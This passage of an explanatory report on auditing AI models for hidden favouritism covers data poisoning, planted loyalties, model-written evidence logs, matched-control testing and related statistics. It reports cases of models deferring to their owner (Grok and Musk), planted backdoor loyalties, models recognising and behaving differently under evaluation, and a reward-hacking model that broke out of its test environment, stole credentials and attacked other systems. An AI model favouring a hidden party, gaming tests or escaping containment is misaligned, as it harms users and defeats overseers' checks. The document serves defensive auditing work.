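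A prompt check would have missed Grok's deference to Musk, because the text sent to the model matched the approved version and a search for "Musk" would have found nothing. To stop this, xAI then added a line saying that Grok's responses must come from its own "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The same search would flag the new prompt, even though the added line tells Grok not to defer to Musk.

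A record of the model's searches would have shown that it was consulting Elon Musk's posts. Suppose a tester asks 200 contested questions ten times each, because the results vary, and collects the searches from all 2,000 answers. A simple program can then pick out searches limited to one person's posts when the question didn't mention that person. If 300 answers involved a search of Musk's posts and no other person came up more than five times, the model is treating Musk's opinions as special. The search record is also better evidence than the model's written reasoning, because the search software records the searches regardless of what the model writes about its motives.

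A search log may not show that a model is relying on a famous person's opinions, because the model may already know them from its training. The model may also favour somebody without consulting their opinions at all, so a log might not help with a case like Grok's lavish praise of Musk in November 2025.

Two days before its public statement, xAI wrote in a comment in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", which implies that the tendency was in the weights and the new line in the prompt only suppressed it. A business that uses the same model with its own prompt might not get that line, so an auditor should test a model both with and without any instruction not to favour someone.

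### What to compare for tool permissions

An AI agent can favour someone through what it writes and, if its tool permissions allow, through actions such as approving a loan or sending a payment. These permissions are ordinary software settings, so they are exact and searchable. They are still hard to check because there are many of them, often in several systems that different people run.

The auditor should collect five things and check each against a record that the same administrators did not write.

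| Collect | Compare with | A possible problem at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each user and customer account | The written policy | Loans to the haulage company skip the human signature |
| Accounts exempt from a limit or check | A list of approved exemptions, with reasons and end dates | An exemption made for a two-week trial still covers a customer two years later |
| Exceptions in the safety and fraud filters | The approved version of each filter | The fraud filter ignores applications from one address |
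| Uses of emergency access | Reports of actual emergencies | An administrator used emergency access on a quiet Tuesday |
| Logging settings, and gaps in the log | Another system's record of the same events | The bank paid out a loan, but the agent's log has no entry for it |

The auditor needs the values of the settings as well as their names, as Alameda's credit limit at FTX showed. It also helps to review each account's privileges together. A bank might reasonably let a trusted customer skip a signature or have a higher loan limit, but a customer with both privileges could borrow a large sum without anyone at the bank deciding to lend it.

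Missing log entries deserve the most suspicion because they can hide the other problems. The auditor should compare the agent's log with records from a system that the agent's administrators don't control. If the bank's payment system shows 2,014 loans paid out through the agent and the agent's log shows 2,007, the auditor should find out who received the other seven. The cause may be innocent, such as a server crash one afternoon, but then the seven borrowers should have nothing in common except when their loans were paid out.

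An auditor who compares settings can find an exception that nobody has used yet. An exception that the model learned in training doesn't appear in any setting, so the auditor has to look at what the agent did to find it.

### Testing 10,000 actions for a favoured party

Suppose the loan assistant is now an agent that can approve loans, change repayment dates and waive fees. Its log for the quarter contains 10,000 completed actions for 1,200 customers. The auditor turns the bank's written policy into a program that marks each action as allowed or not, using the figures on the application rather than the agent's summary of them. The program marks 120 actions, or 1.2 per cent, as not allowed.

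That alone does not suggest favouritism, because agents make mistakes. The auditor next groups the 120 actions by who benefited. If the mistakes were spread randomly across customers, each customer's share of them should roughly match its share of all actions. The haulage company accounts for 150 of the 10,000 actions, or 1.5 per cent, so about 1.8 of the 120 should have benefited it.

| Customer | All actions | Expected against policy | Found against policy |
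|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage company | 150 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Supermarket chain | 800 | 9.6 | 11 |
| Builder | 60 | 0.7 | 3 |
| The other 1,197 customers | 8,990 | 107.9 | 94 |

The supermarket has 11 improper actions and the haulage company has 12, but the supermarket does so much business with the bank that its total is unremarkable. The haulage company has nearly seven times as many as expected. If each of the 120 actions had a 1.5 per cent chance of involving the haulage company, the probability of 12 or more doing so would be less than one in three million.

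The auditor did not suspect the haulage company beforehand and in effect tested all 1,200 customers, any of which might have stood out by chance. A simple, cautious correction is to multiply the probability of the haulage company's result by 1,200. The corrected probability is less than one in 2,500, which is still strong evidence. The builder's result has a probability of about one in 27, so a few like it are bound to turn up among 1,200 customers. The auditor should note the builder and check whether the pattern continues next quarter.

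The haulage company's total may also have an innocent explanation, which is that the company asks for things the policy forbids more often than other customers do, and so benefits from more of the agent's mistakes. To check this, the auditor also needs the requests that the agent turned down, which is a good reason to log refusals. Suppose the log shows that the haulage company made 15 requests against the policy and the agent granted 12 of them, or 80 per cent, while the other customers made 885 and the agent granted 108, or 12 per cent. Asking more often can't explain why the agent granted a larger share of the haulage company's forbidden requests.

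The calculation still doesn't show where the exception is. The auditor would check each of the 12 actions to find out what allowed it. If all 12 relied on the same account setting, the access-control log should show who created it and when. If the settings were normal, the cause could be the prompt, a customer note or the weights, and the auditor could rerun the requests without the note to narrow it down. The bank might also produce a signed agreement giving the haulage company special terms, and the auditor would then ask who knew about it.

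Grouping by customer name can miss a favoured party spread across several accounts. If the haulage company's 12 improper actions had gone to six subsidiaries at two each, none would have stood out. The auditor should repeat the test by ultimate owner, by address and by the bank employee who handles the account. Each extra grouping raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck, so the auditor should also increase the correction for the number of tests.

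This method works only if the policy is exact enough for a program to apply. A limit of 40 per cent is easy to check. If the policy lets the agent waive fees "where appropriate", no waiver clearly breaks it, and a favour to the haulage company would look like ordinary discretion. The bank could replace the phrase with a rule, or have two people who don't know the customers' names judge a sample of the waivers.

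### Known cases in AI agents

There appears to be no public case of an AI agent with a hidden permission that favoured a particular party. FTX's exemptions for Alameda were very similar, but they were in ordinary trading software.

The closest case involving an agent came from xAI in July 2026. Users discovered that running Grok Build in a folder could upload all of its contents to xAI's cloud storage. One person who had run it in their home folder reported that it uploaded their password database, documents and photographs. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, wrote that xAI had switched the feature off and Musk had promised to delete all the data, but had seen no official explanation of why the agent did this. The agent had more access to users' files than they realised, and its developer received the data. But nobody has shown that xAI meant to give itself a secret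 advantage, and a badly designed feature could have done the same thing.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Companies publish little about their agents, and most hidden permissions would be visible only to the people who run the system. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a study of 30 agents. Developers had published a safety document specific to the agent for only four of the 30. Another count found that 23 had no published results from outside testing, and the public record of security incidents or concerns covered only five.

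## Checking the training data

An exception that a model learned in training does not appear in its prompt or settings, but the examples that produced it may still be on the laboratory's servers. A reviewer can search for those examples, ideally before anyone trains a model on them.

Checks should start with the fine-tuning data. It is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, and it is small enough to check. A fine-tuning dataset might contain 40,000 examples, whereas pre-training uses trillions of words. At that scale, even a very good filter lets a lot through. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of planted text. In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If that number were still enough, planted text would need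 to make up only about 0.0003 per cent of the unfiltered data for 250 documents to get past the filter. This is a rough guess, because the experiment used far smaller models.

The last stages of training also matter because later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, this makes a loyalty learned at the end the most likely to survive. But companies keep training their models after release, so a reviewer has to check the data for the launch and every update.

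### What the record should contain

For each fine-tuning example, the reviewer needs to know where it came from, who added or changed it, and which models the laboratory trained on it. An entry for the bank's loan assistant might look like this:

| Item | Entry for example 18,204 |
|---|---|
| Source | A real application from the bank's 2025 files |
| Added by | A data contractor, 3 March |
| Changes | On 9 March a training engineer changed the answer from "refuse" to "approve" |
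| Used in | Fine-tuning run 212, and two later models built on the result |

The reviewer can compare the example with the bank's own file, which would show that the loan officer refused the application. The reviewer then pulls out every other example the same engineer changed. If those are bad too, the last row lists the models the laboratory has to retest or withdraw.

Official guidance already describes most of this. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and four other agencies, recommends keeping data in a signed database that accepts new entries but no edits to old ones, and having whoever revises an example sign the revision. The guide explicitly covers fine-tuning data and advises tracking which data went into which line of models. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Such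 a certificate is weak protection against a hidden exception, because a supplier who didn't know about the exception could sign it honestly.

AI models now write many training examples. Banerjee and Aarne want laboratories to record which model generated each example. If a model later turns out to have a hidden exception, the laboratory can find all the examples it wrote.

A record of the training data includes only what somebody entered. To find examples that bypassed it, the reviewer should compare it with the training software's log. If the record lists 40,000 examples and the log shows that the run used 40,040 different ones, somebody needs to find the 40 that are missing from the record.

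Probably few laboratories could produce such a record today. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sets out a preferred plan in which companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model, and audit the finished model. Its author suspects that the leading companies do only the audits, and expects audits and swap prevention to eventually fall short without data tracking. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also expresses doubt that the necessary logging is in place. Neither gives evidence from inside a company.

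### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's investigation of a harmless habit gives some idea of how tracing works in practice. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The company found the first real clue some months later, after it released GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Investigators then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The cause was a reward signal, an automatic score used in training to encourage some answers over others. OpenAI had designed this one to encourage the Nerdy style, but it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned creatures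 in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused models' own answers as fine-tuning examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins.

The record has to include scoring rules and model-written examples, because a reviewer who had read only the human-written examples would have missed the cause. Finding the cause quickly also matters. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found it, and the model developed the same habit.

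The goblins were an easy case because anyone can search for a word, and many users had seen it. A favour to one haulage company might not involve any unusual words. Searching the data for the company's name would help, but the name will often appear for legitimate reasons. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when it searched for other creatures and found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

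### An AI monitor that reads the examples

If nobody knows what to search for, a reviewer can ask an AI model to read the data. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data they had used to plant a loyalty in models, which made the models encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones at three concentrations and drew 100 random examples from each mix. A monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how concerning each example was as training data, from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or the politician.

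| Planted share of the data | Examples given the top rating | Of those, planted | Planted examples expected in the sample | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.25 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.125 | 32% |

Lamerton and Roger report that the monitor's precision, the share of flagged examples that were really planted, was 71, 60 and 33 per cent in the three samples. Precision doesn't measure how many planted examples the monitor missed. The last column estimates the share of planted examples that the monitor found, by dividing the number found by the number a random sample of 100 should contain on average. Over all three samples, the monitor found 9 of about 22, or roughly 40 per cent.

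This estimate is very rough. One more hit in the bottom row would double its figure, and the real number of planted examples in each sample may have been higher or lower than expected. The estimate may also understate the monitor's performance, because the planted material seems to have included conversations in which the model properly refuses to help, and these would look harmless to any reader.

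Precision fell as the planted share fell because there were fewer planted conversations to find. The monitor itself did not clearly get worse, and in each sample it wrongly flagged two ordinary conversations, or about 2 per cent of them. At lower concentrations, false alarms far outnumber the planted examples found. If 40 of the 40,000 examples for the loan assistant were planted and the monitor performed as it did in the experiment, it would flag about 16 of the 40 along with about 800 ordinary examples. A person would have to read about 50 flagged examples for each planted one. This would be tedious but possible, and Lamerton and Roger point out that a single find is enough to start an investigation.

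The bank's exception is also harder to spot in individual examples. Encouragement of political violence stands out, but an example of the assistant approving a loan at 52 per cent of cash flow looks like an ordinary loan decision. A monitor looking for "concerning" conversations would have no reason to flag it. A program that applies the bank's 40 per cent limit to every example would do much better. If the data contains 2,000 applications between 40 and 55 per cent, and all 40 approvals among them went to the haulage company, the reviewer has found the exception.

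The reviewer should also test the screening itself. Banerjee and Aarne suggest adding known bad examples that the filter ought to catch. If they get through, the filter is too weak or somebody has tampered with it. A test for hidden exceptions could use examples that favour an invented company. Somebody must remove the added examples before training starts.

### How many examples a person has to read

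An AI monitor can read all 40,000 examples. People usually check a random sample, and a small sample can easily miss a few planted examples.

If a share p of the data is planted, one random example is clean with probability 1 − p. A sample of n examples is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)^n, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one planted example is therefore:

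1 − (1 − p)^n

At the lowest concentration in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, 3.125 per cent, a sample of 100 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one planted example. At 0.1 per cent, or 40 examples in 40,000, the chance is under 10 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 3,000, which is 100 hours of reading at two minutes per example. For small shares, the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly 3 divided by the planted share.

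These figures assume that the reader recognises every planted example they read. If the reader catches only 40 per cent of them, like the monitor, p in the formula becomes 0.4 × p. The 96 per cent chance then falls to about 72 per cent, and the 3,000 examples become about 7,500. A laboratory that reads 100 random examples and finds nothing has therefore ruled out very little.

A reviewer who has a suspect can do far better by sampling only the examples connected to that suspect than by sampling the whole dataset. Suppose 600 of the 40,000 examples concern the haulage company, including all 40 planted ones. Almost 7 per cent of that group are planted, so a random sample of about 45 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The same approach works for examples that one employee changed, or that somebody added shortly before training began, which is another reason to keep a good record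 of who changed the data and when.

### How far to trust a clean result

There is a fairly good argument that screening should work better against secret loyalties than against simple backdoors. A broad loyalty probably takes more planted examples, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that each extra example gives a filter another chance to catch something. The examples also have to convey something about the favoured party.

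Lamerton and Roger's results fit this argument. The loyalty became roughly 70 per cent reliable only with the full training set of about 60,000 examples, far more than the simple trigger they used for comparison needed. But the trigger only had to produce one fixed sentence, which is about as simple as a behaviour can be, and the comparison doesn't show that 60,000 was the minimum for the loyalty. The argument also helps least with narrow exceptions. Passing one named company at a looser limit is closer to a simple trigger than to a broad loyalty, so the bank should not count on finding thousands of planted examples.

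*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites studies from 2025 and 2026 which found that harmful influence can survive content screening, though it is less clear whether this extends to complex loyalties. Passing a content screen is therefore not enough to clear a dataset. The record of who added what is still useful when screening finds nothing, because it does not depend on an example looking suspicious. If one engineer added 40 examples outside the normal process, the reviewer can ask why, even if the examples look ordinary.

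### Using the data to decide what to test

Training data can also guide tests of the finished model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), an AI agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The researchers chose harmful datasets that basic checks on individual examples would miss. The agent gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted how many harmful models it would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

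With the training data alone, the agent caught 23.1 per cent. When it could only question the models from before and after fine-tuning, it caught 1.4 per cent. With the data, both models and a full set of testing tools, it caught 56.2 per cent. The combination probably helps because the agent can use odd examples in the data to choose what to test on the model. At the bank, an auditor who noticed several approvals for the haulage company in the data could then submit borderline applications in its name.

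The 56.2 per cent figure is fragile, however. The researchers audited five harmless models 20 times each, so a 1 per cent false alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. When they allowed none, the same set of tools caught only 6.2 per cent, while a smaller set caught 45.3 per cent. The test also included no models trained to favour a particular party, as the harmful ones had learned to ignore safety limits or behave badly in general. Even at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, a laboratory that ran 5,000 fine-tuning jobs a month for customers would have to investigate about 50 harmless ones.

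## Testing behaviour with matched comparisons

A tester who has no access to the training data can still send a model requests and study its answers, but it is hard to know what those answers would have been without favouritism. If the bank's loan assistant approves the haulage company's application with repayments at 48 per cent of its cash flow, the assistant may be breaking the 40 per cent limit for that company alone, or it may be lenient with everybody. To find out, the tester submits the same application under another company's name. This second application is a matched control, a test case identical to another except for the party named in it.

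### Running the comparison

The tester first lists the parties that someone might have wanted to favour. Access lists at the laboratory and the bank show who could have changed the assistant, and the tester includes those people's employers, investors and family businesses. The tester also adds the bank's largest borrowers, the laboratory itself and their competitors, because marking down a company's rival also favours that company.

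The test cases have to be situations where a favour would make a difference. For the loan assistant, that means applications between 40 and 55 per cent. It also helps to include tasks that leave the assistant some discretion, such as summarising an applicant's accounts for a loan officer.

The tester then changes only the name. This is difficult because a real name carries information. The model's training data may include reports that one company nearly went bankrupt last year, which is a good reason to be wary of it. Controls should therefore be similar in size, trade and reputation, and it helps to add an invented company with no reputation. The exception may also depend on a detail other than the name, such as the haulage company's account number. In that case, putting the company's name in another firm's file will not reveal the exception, so the tester should also take the company's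 real file and swap its details one at a time. Each application needs its own session, or the model may process two versions together.

Written answers need interpretation, unlike a simple approval or refusal, and the grader should not know which party an answer concerns. A program can replace every name with "the applicant" before grading. If an AI model does the grading, it should come from a different developer than the system being tested, and people need to check its work. When Lamerton and Roger reviewed 106 answers that their AI grader had flagged for signs of a loyalty, they confirmed only 71. Grading errors that affect all parties equally make a real difference in treatment harder to detect, and a false difference can appear if the errors depend on the party.

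Finally, the tester compares the rates. Here are some invented results for 60 borderline applications, each submitted under four names.

| Name on the application | Passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Haulage company | 41 |
| A rival haulier of similar size | 3 |
| Supermarket chain | 4 |
| Invented company | 2 |

The assistant wrongly passes about 5 per cent of the controls and 68 per cent of the haulage company's applications. If all four totals had been around 41, the bank would have a badly faulty assistant but no sign that it favoured any party.

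### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok began praising Elon Musk extravagantly. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, Grok rated Musk above the basketball player LeBron James for "holistic fitness" and suggested that Musk was smarter than Einstein. When a user asked who was the greatest person in modern history, it named Musk.

Musk blamed the praise on "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to trick the model. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions seemed straightforward, and that the praise began around the time of the Grok 4.1 update. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* also describes many of the prompts as open-ended. Some of the posts were deleted, and xAI did not answer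 Engadget's questions about why.

Matched controls can test Musk's explanation that the wording of the question produced the praise. If it did, the same wording with another executive's name should produce similar praise of that person. Asking only whether Musk is fitter than LeBron James cannot show whether the model favours Musk in particular or praises whoever the question mentions.

One X user tried something close to a matched comparison. The user told Grok that Musk believed population decline had caused the fall of the Roman Empire, and Grok agreed. When the user attributed the same belief to Bill Gates, Grok said that Gates was wrong. The truth of the claim cannot explain the difference. But this was only one pair of answers, known from the user's screenshots. Grok's answers can also vary when the question doesn't, as it had given opposite answers to an identical question about Israel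 that July. A tester would want to repeat each version dozens of times.

Asking many models the same neutral question gives better evidence. CivAI, an American non-profit, built a demonstration that asks 20 models to pick their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A journalist ran it ten times for The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, and nearly every model chose Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 chose xAI's head, Elon Musk, every time, while the older Grok 3 chose Gandhi.

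Adversarial wording cannot explain this preference, because every model got the same question. Models in general also don't seem to prefer the head of the company that built them. The result still doesn't show who caused the preference or whether anyone intended it. Grok 4.1 Fast gave Musk's role in creating it as the reason, which fits xAI's earlier account of a model inferring on its own that it should side with its owner.

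Ridiculous praise is easy to notice, but Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, raises the more serious question of whether Grok's answers are reliable when the truth would hurt Musk's interests. To test this, someone could give Grok the same crash statistics under Tesla's name and under another carmaker's, and compare the safety advice.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

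The American security company CrowdStrike ran a much larger comparison on DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt. One version, for example, mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, and the plain version mentioned no customer. None of these details was relevant to the task.

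The model did each task five times under each of the 121 versions, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. An AI grader scored the security of the code, and it was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike does not mention hiding the customer's identity from the grader.

The model's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time under the plain prompt and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then refused. The researchers ran the model themselves, without DeepSeek's app or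 filters, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

The refusals are strong evidence of different treatment because the gap is so wide, but the Tibet figure is weaker evidence. If the plain version also had 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more in about 3 comparisons out of 100. With 120 other versions, three or four gaps of that size would be unsurprising even if the customer made no difference. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case, and notes that it gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other requests mentioning Tibet. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects. Those results could be much stronger evidence if they combine many versions, but readers can't judge that without the rates.

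In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for Uyghurs. The applications always had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. This comparison is looser because the two requests differed in more than the customer's name.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected its code, a kind of side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Another possible cause is the training data, since The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* suggests that regions such as Tibet may have fewer good programming sources for a model to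 learn from. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* adds that this would explain why the most secure code in CrowdStrike's earlier tests was for the United States. It explains the results for Falun Gong less well, since the movement has its headquarters in the United States.

Adding Malawi as a control could help to separate these explanations. Like Tibet, it has a small software industry, but it is not a particularly sensitive subject for the Chinese government. Scarce training data would be the more likely cause if code for a control system in Malawi were vulnerable as often as code for one in Tibet, and politics would be more likely if the share of vulnerable code stayed near 19 per cent. CrowdStrike's published list of places and groups includes no such control.

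### Auditing models with a known loyalty

Researchers cannot use Grok or DeepSeek-R1 to measure how often behavioural tests succeed, because nobody knows for certain whether either model has a hidden exception. They need a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour.

Lamerton and Roger made their models loyal to a politician from three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged extreme action on the politician's behalf, but only when the user already held extreme views in the politician's favour. In new conversations that met this condition, the three models did so 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the time. They did so in at most 1 of 100 conversations about a different politician, and in at most 5 of 200 when the user did not hold extreme views. The models therefore had a strong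 and specific loyalty for tests to find.

The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five fixed techniques: asking about the loyalty directly, starting the model's answer for it, starting its private notes for it, removing the usual chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique used ten prompts three times each, giving 30 answers per model at each level.

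| What the auditor knew | Best result for any technique and model | Range of the three models' overall rates |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| That loyalties exist, and the politician's name | 17% | 3–6% |
| Both the condition and the name | 33% | 5–17% |

The untrained versions of the models scored zero throughout. In the third row, an auditor who knew exactly what triggered the loyalty still found nothing without the politician's name. Knowing the name therefore helped more than knowing the condition, which is a good argument for starting with a list of candidate names. However, the 17 per cent result represents only 5 answers out of 30.

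These techniques mostly rely on a model revealing its loyalty in words, but a model may act on a loyalty that it can't or won't describe. Lamerton and Roger therefore also used Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model under test. It ran 20 audits of each model at each level. The loyal behaviour appeared only once the agent knew who the politician was, and even then the agent gave trained and untrained models similar scores.

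When Petri was given full information, the loyal behaviour appeared in 8 of 20 audits of the small model, 10 of 20 of the medium and 8 of 20 of the large. But the small model without the loyalty training looked loyal in 14 of 20 audits, more often than the trained one, because it went along with some extreme requests. An auditor who tested only that model, and only with that politician, could have accused an innocent developer.

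Changing the politician gave a clearer result. With everything disclosed, the fixed techniques drew the loyal behaviour from the medium model in 9 of 50 attempts with the real favoured politician, and in 2 to 4 of 50 with each of four alternatives. The gap between 9 and the highest alternative score of 4 is weak evidence on its own, because chance would produce a gap at least that wide almost a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation when the real politician is compared with all four alternatives together.

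The choice of controls also matters. A fourth model, less selective than the others, also favoured some politicians who resembled the intended one. It behaved loyally in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. A tester who used only the first politician as a control would have seen a much smaller difference, so it is sensible to include some controls that closely resemble the suspect and some that don't.

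All these models are small by 2026 standards, and they had one rather unusual loyalty. The haulage company's exception would probably be easier to find, because a single borderline application in the company's name meets the whole activation condition. It is much harder for a tester to play a convincing extremist over several turns of conversation. Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box tests probably need support from data screening and white-box audits.

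### What zero hits in 30 trials means

As with samples of training data, the chance that n independent trials all come back clean is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the rate of favouritism. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 clean trials, this limit is about 9.5 per cent. If the haulage company made 40 borderline applications a year, the assistant could wrongly approve almost four of them and still pass a 30-trial test. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean trials.

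The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers came from ten prompts, and three answers to one prompt give a tester less information than answers to three different prompts. The limit applies only to the kind of situation tested.

Comparing two parties takes more trials, because both rates are uncertain. The usual approximation for the number of trials per party is:

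n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates for the two parties. The value of a depends on the false-alarm rate the tester will accept, and is 1.96 for the customary 5 per cent. The value of b depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent.

Suppose the assistant wrongly approves 12 per cent of the haulage company's borderline applications and 8 per cent of everyone else's. The first factor is 2.8 squared, or 7.84. The second is the sum of 0.1056 and 0.0736, divided by 0.04 squared, which is 112. Multiplying the two gives about 880 trials for each party.

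With 50 candidates, the tester also has to correct for the number of tests. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 50 raises a to 3.29 and the number of trials to about 1,900 per party. Finding a large favour takes far fewer trials. If the true rates were 70 and 5 per cent, 20 trials per party would usually be enough, even after the correction.

When a tester examines 50 parties with the same cases, the other 49 can serve as controls for each one. Their combined rate is known quite precisely, which reduces the trials needed per party from 1,900 to fewer than 900. This works only if the 49 have similar rates. If the assistant is generally more lenient with large companies, the tester should compare each party with others of similar size.

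### Choosing which combinations to test first

Testing 50 parties under 40 possible activation conditions, with 20 runs of each combination, would take 40,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider a search on this scale to take too much computation to be practical, because each of their automated audits is a long conversation that an AI model must also grade. A bank could probably run 40,000 test loan applications, because each is a single request with a yes-or-no answer. But 20 runs per combination would reveal only large favours. With 1,900 runs per combination, the total would be 3.8 million, and correcting statistically for 2,000 combinations instead of 50 parties would raise it further.

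The tester therefore has to choose which candidates to test. Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking them by how plausible the threat is and grouping similar conditions to shorten the list. A sensible ranking would start with parties who stood to gain a lot and had a connection to someone able to change the model. Anything odd involving a party in the training data, the settings or customers' complaints should move that party up the list.

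Testing in two stages also helps. The tester might group the 40 conditions into 8 broad situations and run each of the 50 parties 20 times in each situation, which takes 8,000 trials. In the second stage, the five highest-scoring parties get about 1,300 trials each and a control group gets another 1,300, bringing the total to about 15,800. The second stage needs new cases because the selected parties' high scores will often be partly due to chance. It also needs a much smaller correction for multiple comparisons, since it makes only five.

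This saving increases the risk of missing a favoured party. A party with a true rate of 12 per cent, among 49 others at 8 per cent, has only about a two-in-three chance of reaching the top five in the first stage. The chance is lower if the favour occurs in just one of the eight situations. The tester should also give some trials to randomly chosen parties that rank low on the list, or an insider who can guess the ranking will know which favours are likely to escape detection.

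### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Volkswagen's cars did not, and some AI models may not either. Pistillo and colleagues write that models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. They cite 2026 safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Meta's Muse Spark.

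The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and watched for sabotage of safety research. They found none, though two of the models often refused certain tasks. The institute had made its test environment more realistic, and models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run there from real use. But they could still recognise the alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

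The models did this when asked, which doesn't prove that they notice unprompted or act on what they notice. However, OpenAI found that one model's honesty in alignment tests depended on what it believed the grader wanted. This sensitivity grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

If a model can recognise the test, that weakens a clean result much more than a positive one. A loyal model that recognises the test can apply the rules equally to every applicant, and the tester will see no difference between the haulage company and the controls. If a difference does appear, recognising the test would not usually explain it, because the haulage company's applications look no more like a test than the controls' applications do.

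Matched comparisons can use ordinary cases, such as loan applications, which look less like tests than an invitation to sabotage research does. The tester can copy the layout and small flaws of real applications, then check how realistic the test cases are by mixing 100 of them with 100 real ones and asking the model to sort them. Guessing would sort about 100 of the 200 correctly. If the model gets 160 right, the test cases need more work before finding no exception is good evidence that there is none. The tester should also compare the results with the log of the assistant's real decisions, since an exception that appears only in real use will show up as a pattern there.

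A model can also pass standard tests because the tests never give it a reason to misbehave. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 tasks whose scoring it could cheat. It learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved well beyond those tasks. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version the researchers started from never made unauthorised attacks.

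Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader and no high score to gain by misbehaving. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as a case in which standard evaluations failed to distinguish a misaligned model from ordinary ones, and they link this to models hiding their misalignment and recognising tests. Qi and colleagues' own description suggests the simpler explanation that most of the tests lacked the activation condition. The misbehaviour appeared when the researchers simulated recent real incidents with a score at stake.

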